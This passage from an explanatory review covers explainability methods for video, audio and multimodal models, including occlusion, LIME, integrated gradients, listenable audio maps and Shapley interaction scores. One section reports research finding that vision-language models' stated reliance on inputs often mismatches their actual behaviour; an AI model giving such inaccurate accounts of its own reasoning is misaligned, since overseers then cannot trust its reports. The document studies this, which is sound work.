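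Text is already divided into words, which *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* (Hiley, Preece and Hicks, 2019) treats as the natural units for LIME, but a token may be only part of a word. Suppose the software splits "unhelpful" into "un" and "helpful", and the logit for "negative review" is 2 with the whole word, −2 with only "helpful", and 0 with only "un" or with neither. Occlusion scores each token by how much the logit falls when that token is hidden, so "un" gets 4 and "helpful" gets 2. These scores add up to 6, but hiding the whole word lowers the logit by only 2.

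A word's absence is harder to define. Deleting "not" from "The battery is not good" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning and moves every later word forward one place. The usual alternative is to replace the word with a mask token, a placeholder that networks such as BERT are trained to fill in. This keeps the other words in position, but the network may infer a word for the gap, and "very" fits there as well as "not". Real reviews also don't contain mask tokens, so the token itself may affect the output. Deletion estimates the output if the writer had left the word out, while masking estimates the output if the word were unknown. Both estimates are reasonable to want, and they can give "not" quite different scores.

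### Patches, regions and grey squares

A map that scores every pixel in a 270 by 480 frame has 129,600 units. Hiding one pixel barely changes the model's output, so methods that remove parts of the input work with larger units. Square patches are simple but cut through objects. Superpixels, which are connected regions of similar pixels, follow the edges of objects better but require a separate segmentation program. Hiley and colleagues warn that LIME's random sampling and dependence on segmentation make image maps unstable, so two runs on the same picture can give very different scores. They expect the same problem with videos cut into three-dimensional regions.

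The map also depends on what replaces a hidden region. A grey square adds sharp edges that the photograph did not have, and the network may respond to them. Blur avoids the edges but leaves the colours and rough shapes. Infilling, where a generative model paints in a likely background, looks the most natural. But if the hidden region contained a phone and a hand is still curled around the space, the generative model may well paint another phone.

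The reference input also affects integrated gradients, which multiplies each pixel's average slope by its difference from the reference. With a black reference and an average slope of 2, a pixel of brightness 0.9 gets a score of 1.8 and a pixel of brightness 0.05 gets 0.1. A perfectly black pixel gets 0 whatever the slope. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) shows maps that miss the dark hull of a boat and the dark top of a boot for this reason. A blurred reference failed in the same way on blurry pictures, and a noisy one gave erratic scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

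One remedy is to compute a separate reference for each picture. The software changes the network's weights by one step that makes it worse at classifying the picture. It then alters the picture slightly until the original network's output matches the worsened network's output. This removes the assumption that black means "nothing there", but it makes maps of different pictures harder to compare because they don't share a reference.

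### Movement

Many video networks extend the sliding filters of an image network through time, so that each filter covers a block of consecutive frames and can respond to motion. The map usually appears as a heat map on every frame. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) points out that such a display can't show whether a region scored highly for its shape and colour or for its relation to neighbouring frames. A bright patch on a tennis player's arm could mean that the network used the swing or the white sleeve. A clip that repeats a single frame is a natural reference input for movement, because it keeps the appearance and removes the motion.

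*Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes a method, selective relevance, that works on the finished map instead. It separates the scores for moving content from those for still content, and runs fast enough for developers to use it live. The method showed that a network trained to recognise activities relied heavily on still context, which in a clip of swimming might be the pool.

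Researchers have also tried the split on middle-fusion networks that recognise activities from video and sound. They drew a separate map for each modality and separated the parts that vary over time, so that a developer could focus on what changes in both, such as the sight and sound of a hammer striking. This makes a map easier to read, but the separated scores are only as faithful as the original ones.

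### What counts as silence

*Towards Interpretability in Audio and Visual Affective Machine Learning* (Johnson, Hakobyan and Drimalla, 2023), a review of 29 studies on networks that mostly recognise emotions and facial expressions, observes that some inputs are easier to understand than others. Anyone can recognise a raised eyebrow, so a salience score for "raised eyebrow" is easy to understand. A spectrogram cell is much harder to interpret. One sung note appears as a stack of horizontal stripes because a voice produces its pitch and multiples of that pitch at the same time. If a guitar plays over the singer, a single cell can hold energy from both, so even an expert cannot tell from a bright cell which sound the network used.

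Time windows are easier to interpret, since a listener can play the highlighted half-second, but each window contains every sound made during it. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) therefore separates the sources. Its method, audioLIME, splits a song into parts such as vocals and drums, and LIME then switches these parts on and off. The altered clips still sound like music, which keeps them closer to the network's training data. But the sources must be known in advance, which rules out most street noise, and any vocals that leak into the drum track count as drums.

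Silence seems a natural reference input for sound, and in a waveform it is a run of zeros. Most audio networks, however, use the logarithm of the spectrogram, where a value of 0 corresponds to a strength of 1, so filling a quiet passage with zeros can make it louder.

Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, tested how much the filler used for hidden segments changes an audio map. They used a network that detects singing in 1.6-second excerpts, cut each excerpt into ten segments by time or by frequency, and ran a version of LIME with five different fillers. In six of the eight excerpts they examined closely, no segment ranked in the top three under all five fillers. The top three also stabilized only when LIME used at least 50,000 altered copies of an excerpt.

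To find the best filler, the researchers built excerpts in which they knew where the singing was, by placing three segments of solo singing among seven instrumental ones. They kept the 656 excerpts in which the network correctly detected singing.

| Filler for hidden segments | Map finds all three sung segments | Map finds at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the excerpt | 34% | 84% |
| Zero | 24% | 81% |
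| Random noise | 18% | 80% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7% | 63% |
| (Three segments picked at random) | 1% | 18% |

All the maps did much better than chance, but those made with a nearly silent filler did worst. The figures probably understate what the method can do, because solo singing spliced into instrumental music is unlike anything in the network's training data. The network may also have relied on only two of the three segments. If so, a faithful map would fail this test.

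The excerpt's average is not always the best filler, and not every study includes it as an option. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) hid 100-millisecond segments of the waveform itself, where zero is silence. Noise gave maps closer to the annotated times of the sounds for a network that counts drum kicks, while silence did so for one that recognises speech, music and dogs. They suspect that the best filler depends on the network. SHAP was the best method on the drum task when judged by the drop in the network's output after hiding the top segments, but the worst when judged by the annotations.

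### Explanations that return sound

If people cannot read a spectrogram, the software can play them the part that mattered. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, do this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram $X$ as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

$$X\approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of frequencies, such as those in a dog's bark, and the matching row of $H$ records how strongly that pattern sounds at each moment. The software first learns 100 patterns from training clips and fixes them. It then trains a small network that reads the hidden layers of the classifier and produces $H$. This network has two goals: $WH$ must rebuild the clip, and a simple weighted sum of the pattern strengths, pooled over time, must reproduce the classifier's output. With $z_k$ for the pooled strength of pattern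 $k$ and $\theta_{ck}$ for its weight in the sum for class $c$, the pattern's relevance is

$$r_k=\frac{z_k\,\theta_{ck}}{\max_l|z_l\,\theta_{cl}|}$$

The software keeps the patterns above a threshold and includes their share of each spectrogram cell in the explanation. If the kept patterns account for 3 units of a cell and the others for 1, the explanation includes three quarters of the cell's content. A spectrogram leaves out the phase, the position of each wave in its cycle, so the software takes the phase from the original recording to convert the result back into sound.

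Parekh and colleagues tested this on ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings of 50 everyday sounds. Removing every pattern with a relevance above 0.1 lowered the probability of the predicted class by a median of 0.113, while removing equally many random patterns lowered it by less than 0.0001. The chosen patterns therefore matter to the classifier, but their effect in a typical clip is small. A bigger concern is that the weighted sum that supplies the relevances picked the same class as the classifier in only 65.7% of clips, so for the other third, the relevances come from a sum that predicts a different class from the network it is supposed to explain.

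*Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2023) introduces PIQ, which uses quantisation instead of the weighted sum. Quantisation means replacing a list of numbers with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. If the codebook holds (1, 0) and (0, 1), the list (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0). PIQ reserves part of the codebook for each class. When the classifier predicts "dog", PIQ replaces the classifier's hidden numbers with the nearest "dog" entries. A decoder, which is a network that turns such entries back into a full-size output, then converts them into a mask over the spectrogram. Since the "dog" entries were learned from dogs, they should be unable to represent a siren in the same recording.

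In a test on eight sound mixtures, 22 listeners preferred PIQ to the factorisation method. But the decoder's training target for audio is the loud part of a clean recording, which for a dog's bark is the whole bark. If the classifier recognises the bark from its first 50 milliseconds, PIQ will still tend to return all of it. The result sounds better but is less faithful to what the classifier used. PIQ's main faithfulness scores cover only images.

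The same researchers then trained a decoder on the classifier's own responses. L-MAC, which Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, introduced, looks for a mask $M$ that minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(M\odot X),\,y\big)-\lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-M)\odot X),\,y\big)+R(M)$$

Here $y$ is the class that the classifier predicted for the whole clip, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the classifier gives $y$ a high probability. The first term favours masks that keep enough sound for the prediction, the second favours masks that leave out nothing useful for it, and $R$ favours small masks. The mask is applied to an ordinary spectrogram, which software can turn back into sound. During training, the software converts the masked spectrogram into the mel spectrogram that the classifier needs.

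On noisy ESC-50 clips, the kept sound alone raised the classifier's confidence in 36% of cases, against 8.5% for masks from Grad-CAM. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because L-MAC's training rewards almost exactly what the score measures and Grad-CAM has no such training. The results on clips mixed with speech are more impressive. L-MAC's masks covered about 5% of the spectrogram, yet removing that part lowered the class score by 0.33, nearly as much as removing everything (0.35). Grad-CAM's covered 22% and lowered it by 0.28. However, on the noisy clips, the classifier assigned the kept sound to the original class only 42% of the time. More often than not, then, the sound that a user hears would not have led the classifier to its own prediction. (For mixtures of two clips the figure was 81%.)

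Later versions mostly apply the method to more kinds of classifier or improve the sound. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends it to classifiers that can recognise classes without training examples of them. In *LMAC-TD*, Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024) produce the waveform directly, using a network designed to separate sound sources. They report clearly better audio quality in a listening test, with no loss of faithfulness.

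### Models that answer questions about sound

Audio-language models take a recording and a question and reply in text. Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested five of them on artificial ten-second scenes, with yes-or-no questions such as whether one sound came before another. They cut each scene into 20 windows of half a second, used silence for absent windows, and computed Shapley values for the gap between the logits of "yes" and "no". Because they had built the scenes, they knew when the relevant sound occurred and could measure how densely the attribution fell on it:

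$$D=\frac{\text{share of attribution on the sound}}{\text{share of the clip that the sound fills}}$$

A bark that fills 10% of the clip and gets 30% of the attribution has a density of 3. Morais and colleagues call an answer grounded if the density is above 1.

Between 67% and 73% of the wrong answers were grounded, as were 69% to 73% of all answers, so a map that points at the right sound is very weak evidence that the answer is correct. The share of attribution on the right sound was also nearly the same for all five models (26% to 31%), although their accuracy ranged from 55% to 78%. Morais and colleagues conclude from the wrong answers that the models usually find the right sound and then misinterpret it, which may be true. They caution that the results may depend on the size of the windows and on what replaces them. Because they used only five random orders per question, they draw conclusions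 about averages and not about single maps.

Silence can also replace a whole recording. *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?* (2026) compares a model's internal activity on a recording with its activity on silence. Amplifying the difference raised accuracy on a test of audio understanding by up to 8 percentage points without retraining, which suggests the models had been underusing the recording.

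Other researchers use audio-language models to interpret the maps. Bolaños and colleagues had added coughs to the "happy" clips in a set of emotional speech, and used their time-based maps to expose the shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) automates the search for such shortcuts. Its method silences every stretch of a clip below an importance threshold, has six audio-language models describe what remains, and condenses the descriptions from 30 clips per class into five recurring concepts. A person can then notice "coughing" in the list for "happy" without listening to all the clips. Five of the six models were also tested in TRACE, where they got up to 45% of the questions wrong, so the method badly needs its last step, which checks whether the models agree.

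### Ten words and two hundred patches

A map of a multimodal prediction has to score different kinds of unit together. *MusicLIME* (Sotirou, Lyberatos and colleagues, 2024) does this for a network that predicts a song's genre from its sound and lyrics. It cuts each clip into ten time segments and separates each segment into vocals, drums, bass and other instruments, which gives 40 audio units. Each word of the lyrics is also a unit. A single LIME fit to 5,000 altered copies then gives every unit a coefficient. On average over many songs, words scored highest for hip hop and sounds for punk. Most people would expect this result, but the paper includes neither a test of faithfulness nor a study with listeners.

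Sotirou and colleagues also tried a measure that lowers the score of any unit that matters for several genres. This unfairly penalized the audio units. A word is the same in every song, but "vocals" can be a lullaby in one song and screaming in another, so the audio units mattered for many genres. The team recommended a plain average instead.

A plain average doesn't put the units on one scale, though. Suppose ten words share 60% of the attribution equally and 200 patches share the other 40%. Each word then scores 0.06 and each patch 0.002, so a word looks thirty times as important as a patch, although the text as a whole has only one and a half times the picture's share. Stretching the colours of each modality separately doesn't make them comparable by eye either, because the brightest patch then looks as important as the brightest word.

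Adding up the scores within each modality doesn't solve this, because the sums depend on the segmentation. In the toy network where either the word "phone" or a picture of a phone is enough for an output of 1, the word and the picture region each had a Shapley value of 0.5. Suppose the region is cut into nine patches. If any one patch is enough for the network to recognise the phone, the ten units are interchangeable and each gets 0.1, so the word drops to 0.1 and the picture's total rises to 0.9. If the network needs all nine patches, the word gets 0.9, because it adds nothing only when it comes last of the ten, and the picture's total falls to 0.1. The network and the input haven't changed, so whoever chooses the patch size can unintentionally decide which modality appears to matter.

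Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it scores each number in the input before anyone groups them, so a region's total score does not depend on how the region is divided. It still needs a reference input for each modality, and there is no common measure for comparing how empty a black image, a row of mask tokens and ten seconds of silence are.

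## How much did each modality contribute, and did they act together?

Suppose a network is given a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and predicts pneumonia. A heat map marks cloudy patches in the lungs, and the word "cough" is highlighted in the notes. Doctors associate both with pneumonia, so the network appears to have used both kinds of evidence, but it may have ignored the X-ray and relied on the fact that notes containing "cough" usually come with a pneumonia label. Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, uses this example to argue that researchers should stop explaining multimodal models one modality at a time.

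The false impression can come just from scaling each map's colours separately. On a common scale, an occlusion map of an ignored X-ray would be blank, because hiding any part of the X-ray doesn't change the model's output. Agarwal's claim that neither map can expose the shortcut is therefore too strong. But a common scale doesn't help when one modality changes what the other contributes, as when someone says "great job" in a sarcastic voice.

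Agarwal proposes three criteria for explanations of multimodal models. Modality influence compares the output $f(x)$ with the output after a reference input replaces modality $m$, written $f(x_{-m})$. If the output changes a lot, the explanation $E_m$ for that modality must change too:

$$\lVert E_m(x)-E_m(x_{-m})\rVert\;\ge\;\alpha_m\,|f(x)-f(x_{-m})|-\beta_m$$

with constants $\alpha_m>0$ and $\beta_m\ge0$. According to Agarwal, this prevents an explanation from overstating or understating a modality's role, but the inequality only limits understatement. Replacing the ignored X-ray leaves the output unchanged, so the right-hand side is zero or less and any heat map passes, including the bright false one. An upper limit on the change in $E_m$ would catch it.

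Synergistic faithfulness requires that the output barely change when only the highlighted parts of a modality are kept, and change by at least a set amount when only those parts are removed. In the toy network where either the word "phone" or a picture of a phone is enough, removing one cue does not change the output, so even a correct map fails the removal test. Unified stability requires that small changes to one modality cause only small changes in the explanations of all modalities.

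Agarwal proposes these criteria but does not score any explanation method against them, and the pneumonia case is only an illustration. The paper's own measurements cover two examples. In one, a small change to a photograph of a dog left the model's caption the same but moved the concept "memes" above "puppy" and "labrador" in the explanation's ranking.

### Each modality's share

One way to test whether a model uses its images is to remove them and measure how far its accuracy falls. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) gives two reasons why this test can fail. First, a model that misreads a picture and answers wrongly will probably also answer wrongly without it, so accuracy doesn't fall even though the model used the picture. Second, when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a picture, removing the picture can leave the correct answer unchanged. If the caption is about a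 cat and the picture shows a dog, "no match" is correct, and it is still correct when the picture is blank.

MM-SHAP therefore ignores accuracy and adds up the Shapley values $\phi_j$ of the words and image patches behind a single prediction:

$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{j\in\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

The image share is the remainder. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two words that contribute +0.5 and −0.5 count as 1, although together they don't change the output. The share therefore measures how active a modality is, not its net effect. It also depends on the number of patches, like every sum of Shapley values. Parcalabescu and Frank usually use 16 patches per picture, with more and smaller patches for longer texts, to keep the image and text inputs similar in length. That makes the comparison less arbitrary,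 but a different grid could still give a different share.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested six image-text models on captions and on slightly altered versions that no longer fitted the pictures. On the original captions, the average text share was 50.7% for CLIP, which encodes pictures and texts separately and compares the results. It was 41.9% for LXMERT, which mixes the two in joint layers, and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether such models favour text or images. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute the disagreement to accuracy-based measures and conclude that some models favour text and others favour images.

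A model's text share can also stay nearly the same while its accuracy falls sharply, so an even split between modalities doesn't mean the model is accurate. In a counting test designed to catch models that favour small numbers, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69% to 43%, but its text share only moved from 47% to 46%.

### Either cue, or both together

A share of 50% for each modality can describe very different models. As the toy networks showed, the word and the picture have Shapley values of 0.5 each whether either cue suffices (OR) or the network needs both (AND). The same is true if it simply adds half a point for each. To separate these cases, one can ask whether the picture's effect depends on the word:

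$$I=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0)$$

This interaction term is the effect of adding the picture when the word is present, minus the effect of adding it when the word is absent. The table compares four networks on an input with both cues, using 0 as the reference.

| Network | Output with neither cue, word only, picture only, both | Shapley values of word and picture | Interaction $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
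| Either cue suffices (OR) | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 |
| Both are necessary (AND) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 |
| Half a point for each | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Exactly one cue (exclusive-or) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 |

The exclusive-or network is the worst case for a salience map. Each cue raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. These effects average to a score of 0 for each cue, so the map is blank even though the network relies entirely on the two cues.

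The same idea works with more than two units. The Shapley interaction index averages the term over every set $S$ of other units that might already be present:

$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{2(n-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big]$$

With only two units, $\phi_{12}$ and $\phi_{21}$ are each half of $I$. Subtracting a unit's interactions from its Shapley value leaves its main effect, $\phi_{ii}$. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treat whole modalities as the units and define a score called InterSHAP:

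$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\Phi_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\Phi_{ij}}$$

where $\Phi_{ij}$ is the average of $\phi_{ij}$ over a data set, without its sign. A version for single inputs removes the sign first. On the toy input, AND has no main effects and scores 100%. OR has two main effects of 1 and two interaction halves of −0.5, which gives $1/3$, or 33%. The score no longer shows that one interaction was positive and the other negative, so a moderate InterSHAP may just mean that two modalities carry the same information.

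Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data. When all the information was in one modality, a trained network scored 0.2%, and when only the combination of modalities was informative, it scored 98%. With the same information in both modalities, it scored 38.6%, close to the score for the toy OR. But a network trained on random data, with nothing to learn, scored 57.8%. InterSHAP measures how much the modalities interact in a model, whether or not this helps it predict.

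The score also depends on the reference used for absent cues. Setting absent cues to zero gives the exclusive-or input in the table a score of 50%. Averaging over their possible values instead removes the main effects and raises the score to 100%. Wenderoth and colleagues report an average of 96.9% for single inputs to their exclusive-or function.

The choice of output scale also affects the measured interaction. Suppose each cue adds 2 to a logit that starts at 0. The logit is a sum, so it has no interaction. But the probabilities are 50% with neither cue, 88% with one and 98% with both, and their interaction term is −0.28. The S-shaped curve that turns logits into probabilities has created an interaction that the network didn't learn. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) adapts the score to a network that estimates brain-tumour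 patients' risk from tissue images and gene activity. It uses the raw log-risk for the same reason.

Trained networks can have very low InterSHAP scores. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a training objective meant to encourage interaction, which raised the score from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour data set and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital records. *MSCR* (2026) reports that a different training method raised scores in three tests on audio and video networks. Both papers present a higher score as an improvement, although the random-data result shows that interaction can rise without any benefit.

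None of these scores shows which word interacted with which part of the picture. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) applies the interaction index to every pair of an image patch and a word, so each word gets its own heat map of positive and negative interactions. It needs only the model's outputs, but it has to score 49 pairs for each word if the picture has 49 patches. With 128 randomly sampled sets $S$, one example took 70 seconds on a laptop.

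In one example, a model correctly answered "no" to the question "Are both dogs white?", and negative interactions outweighed positive ones. Wang and Wang interpret the negative scores on the white dog as the model filtering out misleading evidence. They may be right, but a negative score only means that the patch and the word contribute less together than the sum of their separate contributions, which can also happen when they carry the same information, as with OR. In their six question-answering examples, positive interactions made up 41% to 57% of the total for correct answers and 42% to 62% for wrong ones, so the balance doesn't indicate whether the model is right.

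*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) also computes interactions, because popular salience maps leave them out. *MultiViz* (2022) looks for them with second derivatives, which measure how the slope for one input changes as another input changes. This takes much less computation than running the model on many altered inputs, but it can miss interactions that come from sharp corners in the model's output. For example, the toy OR network, $\min(1,t+v)$, is two flat pieces that meet at an edge. Its second derivative is 0 everywhere except on that edge, although its interaction term is −1.

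### Taking the interaction out

One can also remove the interaction and see whether the model gets worse. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, do this by pairing every text in a test set with every image. They run the model on all $N^2$ pairs and compute

$$\hat f(t_i,v_i)=\frac1N\sum_j f(t_i,v_j)+\frac1N\sum_j f(t_j,v_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k}f(t_j,v_k)$$

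The first average is the text's typical score across images, and the second is the image's typical score across texts. Both include the overall average, so the last term subtracts it once. The result, called the additive projection, is the sum of a text score and an image score that comes closest to the model's outputs over all the pairs. But most of those pairs are mismatched, such as a beach photograph with a caption about a football match, and a model may behave oddly on inputs unlike its training data.

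Two sets of questions about pictures were designed to be hard to answer from one modality. The projection lowered LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on one set and from 60.3% to 41.0% on the other, so LXMERT clearly used interactions between the modalities. The remaining accuracy was still well above that of always giving the most common answer (23.4% and 18.1%), so the separate modalities also helped.

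The result was different for ordinary social-media posts. Hessel and Lee trained models on seven tasks, including predicting the sentiment of tweets and the popularity of Reddit posts, and found that the projection did essentially as well as the full model on six of them. On one sentiment task, a model that could use interactions scored 80.9%, its projection scored 80.7%, and a simple additive model scored 76.1%. Interactions therefore accounted for little of the first model's advantage over the additive one. The more flexible model had apparently found better separate scores for text and images. The influencer system also predicts an audience's reaction and ends in a sum. For tasks of this kind, a sum may lose very little accuracy.

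However, unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a model has no interactions. Suppose the AND network's four inputs are equally common. Its average output is 0.5 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. The same holds for the picture, and the overall average is 0.25. The projection is therefore $0.5+0.5-0.25=0.75$ with both cues, 0.25 with one and −0.25 with neither. If outputs above 0.5 count as "yes", the projection still gets all four answers right, although the network has an interaction of +1 and needs both cues.

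With exclusive-or, every average is 0.5, so the projection is 0.5 for every input and can get only two of the four answers right. Hessel and Lee point out that a sum can fit 14 of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two binary inputs, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With three binary features per modality, however, no sum perfectly fitted any of the more than five million random logical functions they tried. So when the projection leaves accuracy unchanged, this shows only that a sum would do equally well on that test set.

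### Maps of the separate parts

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, use the same split to draw maps. They call the additive part the unimodal contributions and define the rest as the interaction:

$$f(t,v)=\hat f(t,v)+\big[f(t,v)-\hat f(t,v)\big]$$

LIME then explains the unimodal and interaction parts separately for each modality, producing four maps per prediction. In one example, LXMERT correctly answered "glass" when asked what a table was made of. An ordinary LIME map highlighted the table and a glass bottle. The unimodal image map also included the bottle, because any glass object makes "glass" a likelier answer to an unknown question. The interaction map highlighted only the table.

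Lyu and colleagues tested the method on a small network trained on an artificial task, in which the answer depended on the sum of all the numbers in two lists plus the products of matching entries. The unimodal maps had correlations of about 0.98 with the true separate effects, and the interaction maps had correlations of about 0.95 with the products. Ordinary LIME mixed the two kinds of effect, and its correlation with each was 0.63 to 0.70. The researchers also found that the unimodal image map stayed almost identical when they changed the question about a picture. This is weak evidence for the method, because the map averages over questions by design and would stay the same whatever the model did.

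DIME also exposed cases where the text dominated. In one, the interaction map showed that LXMERT had found the relevant baseball bat, but the text's own contribution toward "glove" was so strong that the model gave that answer. An ordinary map highlighting the bat would have suggested that the model had missed nothing. However, DIME needs $N^2$ runs to set up for two modalities and $N^3$ for three.

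LEMON, by Qin and colleagues, gives up the interactions and is much cheaper. To LIME's weighted fit it adds a penalty that groups the units by modality:

$$\lambda(1-\rho)\sum_m\tau_m\lVert\beta_{g_m}\rVert_2+\lambda\rho\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

Here $\beta_{g_m}$ is the vector of coefficients for modality $m$, and $\lVert\beta_{g_m}\rVert_2$ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty on this length can push all of a modality's coefficients to zero at once, while the last term, the sum of the absolute coefficients, removes single units. $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalties, $\rho$ sets the balance between them, and $\tau_m$ corrects for the size and variance of each group. After the fit, $\lVert\beta_{g_m}\rVert_2$ is the modality's score.

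The length of the coefficient vector depends on how finely the input is divided. If a region with a coefficient of 1 is split into four regions with coefficients of 0.25 each, the sum is still 1 but the length is 0.5. A weighted sum also cannot represent interactions. When fitted without a penalty and with equal weights on all four masks, it gives AND and OR the same coefficients, 0.5 for each input.

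On questions about pictures, LEMON needed 35 times fewer model runs than MM-SHAP and 67 times fewer than DIME to explain CLIP. For LXMERT the figures were about 20 and 51. It saved less time, running 2 to 8 times faster than DIME but only 1.3 to 1.5 times faster than MM-SHAP. Deleting the units LEMON ranked highest changed the output more than deleting MM-SHAP's top units, and almost as much as deleting DIME's. LEMON's rankings for CLIP were the least repeatable of the three, with a correlation of 0.68 between runs, against 0.92 for DIME.

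Qin and colleagues also tried LEMON on a network that finds abnormalities from a chest X-ray, a clinical note and vital signs, which is close to Agarwal's imagined case. Over 24 predictions, the X-ray's share averaged 68%, the note's 26% and the vital signs' 6%. The eight image regions with the most positive evidence covered a median of 97% of the area radiologists had marked, but only 41% of the evidence in those regions lay inside the marked area. The comparison covers very few cases and tests only plausibility, since the network may not use the areas that a radiologist would.

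### When one input is enough

A model can also neglect inputs within a single modality. In *ASTERISM*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 32,688 multi-image questions from 19 public benchmarks and found that 24.2% could be answered with only one image or none. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show that a model compares images.

To test the models themselves, they turned all but one image grey and measured how much of the benefit of the images remained:

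$$\rho=\frac{\text{accuracy with one image}-\text{accuracy with none}}{\text{accuracy with all images}-\text{accuracy with none}}$$

Across 23 open models, the median was 0.78 on questions that one input could settle and 0.18 on questions that needed several images. For three models, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers on the questions that needed several images repeated an answer the same model gave when it saw only one of the images. Wrong options picked at random would have matched in 46% to 53% of cases. The models often seem to answer from one image even when they need more, although a repeated answer doesn't prove that the model reached it in the same way both times.

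Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, cite later work by Parcalabescu and Frank which found that, in models that generate text, text contributed more than images on every task tested. The experiment that amplified the difference between a recording and silence suggested that audio-language models also underuse sound. These results fit the worry about the ignored X-ray, but LXMERT leaned toward images in the MM-SHAP tests, so the pattern isn't universal.

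### What a model says it relied on

Researchers can also ask a vision-language model which input mattered. Javadov and colleagues tested whether the replies match the model's behaviour. They gave ten models two inputs, such as a film's plot summary and poster, and asked for the film's genres. They also asked each model what it would have answered from the summary alone and from the poster alone. Then they ran the model on each input alone and compared its actual answers with its predictions.

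If only the summary leads to the same answer as both inputs together, the test counts the summary as decisive. If each input alone leads to that answer, either is enough, as in OR. If neither does, the model needs both, as in AND. For the films, the models needed both inputs in 14.3% of cases according to their replies, but in 38% according to their behaviour. The summary alone was decisive in 48.8% of cases according to their replies, but in 25.5% according to their behaviour. These are totals, so they don't show how often the reply and the behaviour agreed on the same film.

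The models' replies also overstated redundancy. Some mathematical problems came as a text and a picture with exactly the same information. For one type of problem, the replies implied that either version was enough in 88.3% of cases, but the answers confirmed this in only 54.6%. A model can read one version better than the other even when both contain the same information.

The researchers then withheld one input and asked the models to predict the answer they would give if they had it. For the films, supplying the missing input changed the answer in a median of 70.1% of cases, while the models predicted a change in 9.6%. Across all tasks, models and missing inputs, the answers changed more often than the models predicted in 78 of 80 comparisons, and in the other two no answer changed.

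Part of the gap between predicted and actual changes could come from the prompt, which told the models that repeating their current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint for two models raised the predicted changes for the films from 10.3% to 32.0%, but actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 comparisons across several alternative wordings. Asking for an explanation can itself change a model's answer, so the researchers repeated the comparison with the same prompt on both sides, and the gap remained. When genre lists with a 75% overlap counted as the same, 62.9% of the film answers still changed, so the gap doesn't come from requiring identical lists.

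In one task, though, the models' replies were a better guide to the relevant evidence than the behavioural test was. The task had 55 driving questions, each with six camera views that the researchers divided into two sets. People had marked which view contained the evidence for each answer. The models often gave the same answer from either set, perhaps because the answer was obvious, and in those cases the behavioural test could not single out one set. Even when a method did single out one set, that set contained the evidence in 97.3% of cases for the replies, compared with 86.9% for the behavioural test. A model can therefore identify the right evidence in its reply even if it would have given the same answer without that evidence.

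## Where does the claim that after-the-fact interpretation costs no accuracy come from?

The claim comes from marketing research, where models with hand-made features were easy to interpret but neural networks tended to predict better. In December 2020, Rajaram and Manchanda wrote that their study of influencer videos "avoids making a trade-off between interpretability and predictive ability", because they trained networks on the raw videos and interpreted the networks afterwards.

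To support this claim, a study would have to compare the networks with a readable model of the same videos and check whether the interpretation matches what the networks use. Rajaram and Manchanda did very little of either.

### What the networks predicted

Rajaram and Manchanda drew three influencers at random from a Forbes list for each of 11 product categories, such as beauty, gaming and travel, and then 50 videos from each of the 33 channels. After they removed videos with likes, dislikes or comments switched off, 1,620 remained. Views per video ranged from about 40 to over 40 million, with a median of 140,000.

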